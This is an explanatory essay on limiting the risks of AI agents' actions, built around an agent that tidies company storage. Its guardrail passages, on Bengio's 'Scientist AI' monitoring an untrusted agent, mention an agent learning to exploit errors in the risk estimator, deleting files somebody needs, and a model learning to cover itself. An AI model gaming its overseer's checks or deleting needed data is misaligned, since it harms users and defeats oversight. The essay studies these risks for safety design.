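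Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If every turn carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is about 93 per cent. If each deletion carries a 0.2 per cent risk, an agent that deletes 1,000 folders has an 86 per cent chance of deleting at least one that somebody needs. The company needs a limit for the whole job as well as for each action.

Moving from a game to a real company raises further problems. Bengio and colleagues don't yet know how to calculate the probabilities efficiently, how to turn a written description of harm into something a model can estimate, or how to ensure the agent hasn't learned to exploit errors in the estimator.

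*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the guardrail be a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for trusting such a system. The system's training would never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The training data would also record most ordinary text as a claim that somebody made, so that the system treats people's goals and opinions as evidence to explain rather than adopting them.

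Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions and nothing in the training would favour that pattern. The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. Such errors are the storage agent's most common problem, since the files may contain no sign that an auditor will want them. The researchers also specify what the data-labelling system must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

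The proposed guardrail would not use expected value either. It withholds an answer that would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. Increasing a risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does increasing it from 10 to 18 per cent, so the guardrail treats the two increases alike. An expected-value calculation would count the second as about 80 times as bad.

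Another objection, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), is that if the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. This matters less for storage, because a guardrail that only has to recognise doubtful folders and refer them to a person can be simpler than the agent it checks.

### Rating the parts before judging the whole

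A company that doubts its agent's probabilities could still make it examine the evidence in a fixed order. Kahneman developed such a procedure in 1956, when the Israeli army asked him to improve its interviews with recruits. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression, which predicted very little. Kahneman gave them factual questions to ask and had them rate six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty.

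The interviewers hated having to switch off their intuition. Kahneman recalls in Duke's *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* that it was "almost a mutiny", so he offered a compromise. After the six ratings, they could close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the old impressions had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score did just as well as the average, and combining the two did best.

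Kahneman concluded that intuition improves when people delay it. The army's results don't quite prove this, because the new interview also collected better facts. Interviewers who had the same facts but gave their overall score first might have improved too.

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how Kahneman and two colleagues later adapted the method for company boards. The board chooses a handful of attributes in advance, and its staff rate each one independently, on its own evidence. The board waits until it can see all the ratings before discussing the decision as a whole, unless someone has already found a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud. One venture capital firm that adopted the procedure reported better decisions, but the effects would take years to measure.

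The article advises against giving the attributes fixed weights, partly because executives reject such a mechanical method. But research on formulas favors fixed weights, since even equal weights predicted better than many experts. An agent wouldn't reject a formula out of pride, so a company could record both a weighted score and the agent's overall judgment, and check whether combining them predicts best, as it did in the army.

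Klein, who developed the recognition-primed decision model, is less willing to leave intuition until last. He argues in *When to Consult Your Intuition* that breaking a decision into parts can destroy a good first impression. He would follow Kahneman when hiring, when the decision-maker lacks experience, or when the attributes have proved useful. He would start with intuition when time is short or someone has just made up the attributes, since improvised attributes may overlap or leave out what matters most. An agent that invents new headings for every folder has this problem, so the company should choose the headings.

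AI researchers use similar procedures to prevent what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a judgment about one quality influences judgments about the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has AI judges consider one criterion at a time in its main tests. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), AI judges detected errors more accurately when they assessed a research agent's work in small pieces than all at once. The scoring model in *CARE-RL* (2026) follows Kahneman's order more closely on some tasks, where it judges each aspect and then gives an overall score based on those judgments.

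None of these shows that delaying the overall judgment helps an agent choose an action, but the procedure would be easy to try on stored files. The agent could rate each of the four clues used in the points score in a separate conversation. In a final conversation, it would see all four ratings and estimate the overall risk.

### What developers and governments ask for now

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies don't require an agent to state numerical estimates before it acts, and neither do the European Union's AI Act or Singapore's framework for AI agents. They do call for caution, human oversight or records, and estimates could support each of these.

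Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules and decision procedures. They accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for manipulators to get around. They think rules make most sense when errors are very harmful, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. An irreversible deletion based on an overconfident estimate meets the first two conditions, so requiring a calculation above a threshold would fit this approach much better than requiring one before every action.

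Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help, may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A compulsory table could have a similar effect if the agent learned to treat it as a way to avoid blame. Explaining the table's purpose and not requiring it for trivial actions might reduce that danger.

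The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, addresses cases like the storage agent's. It warns that an assistant might misunderstand a task and delete a user's files (OpenAI, 2025). It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also recommends expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully limiting their effects on the real world. An agent could follow all of this by asking "Do you still need these?" without calculating anything.

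In the 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI had similarly suggested requiring human approval for some high-stakes actions, making agents' activity and reasoning easier for users to follow, and keeping a reliable way to shut agents down. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, also recommends limiting what agents can do and having people approve important steps, such as irreversible ones.

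The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must log events automatically and allow effective human oversight. People seriously affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The instructions for a high-risk system must also include its accuracy, but this describes the system in general, not the risk of one decision. An agent that tidies a company's storage would not normally count as high-risk.

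The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the logging and oversight duties for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027 at the latest. A company that uses agents for such work should check which date applies and whether its logs would let someone explain a decision.
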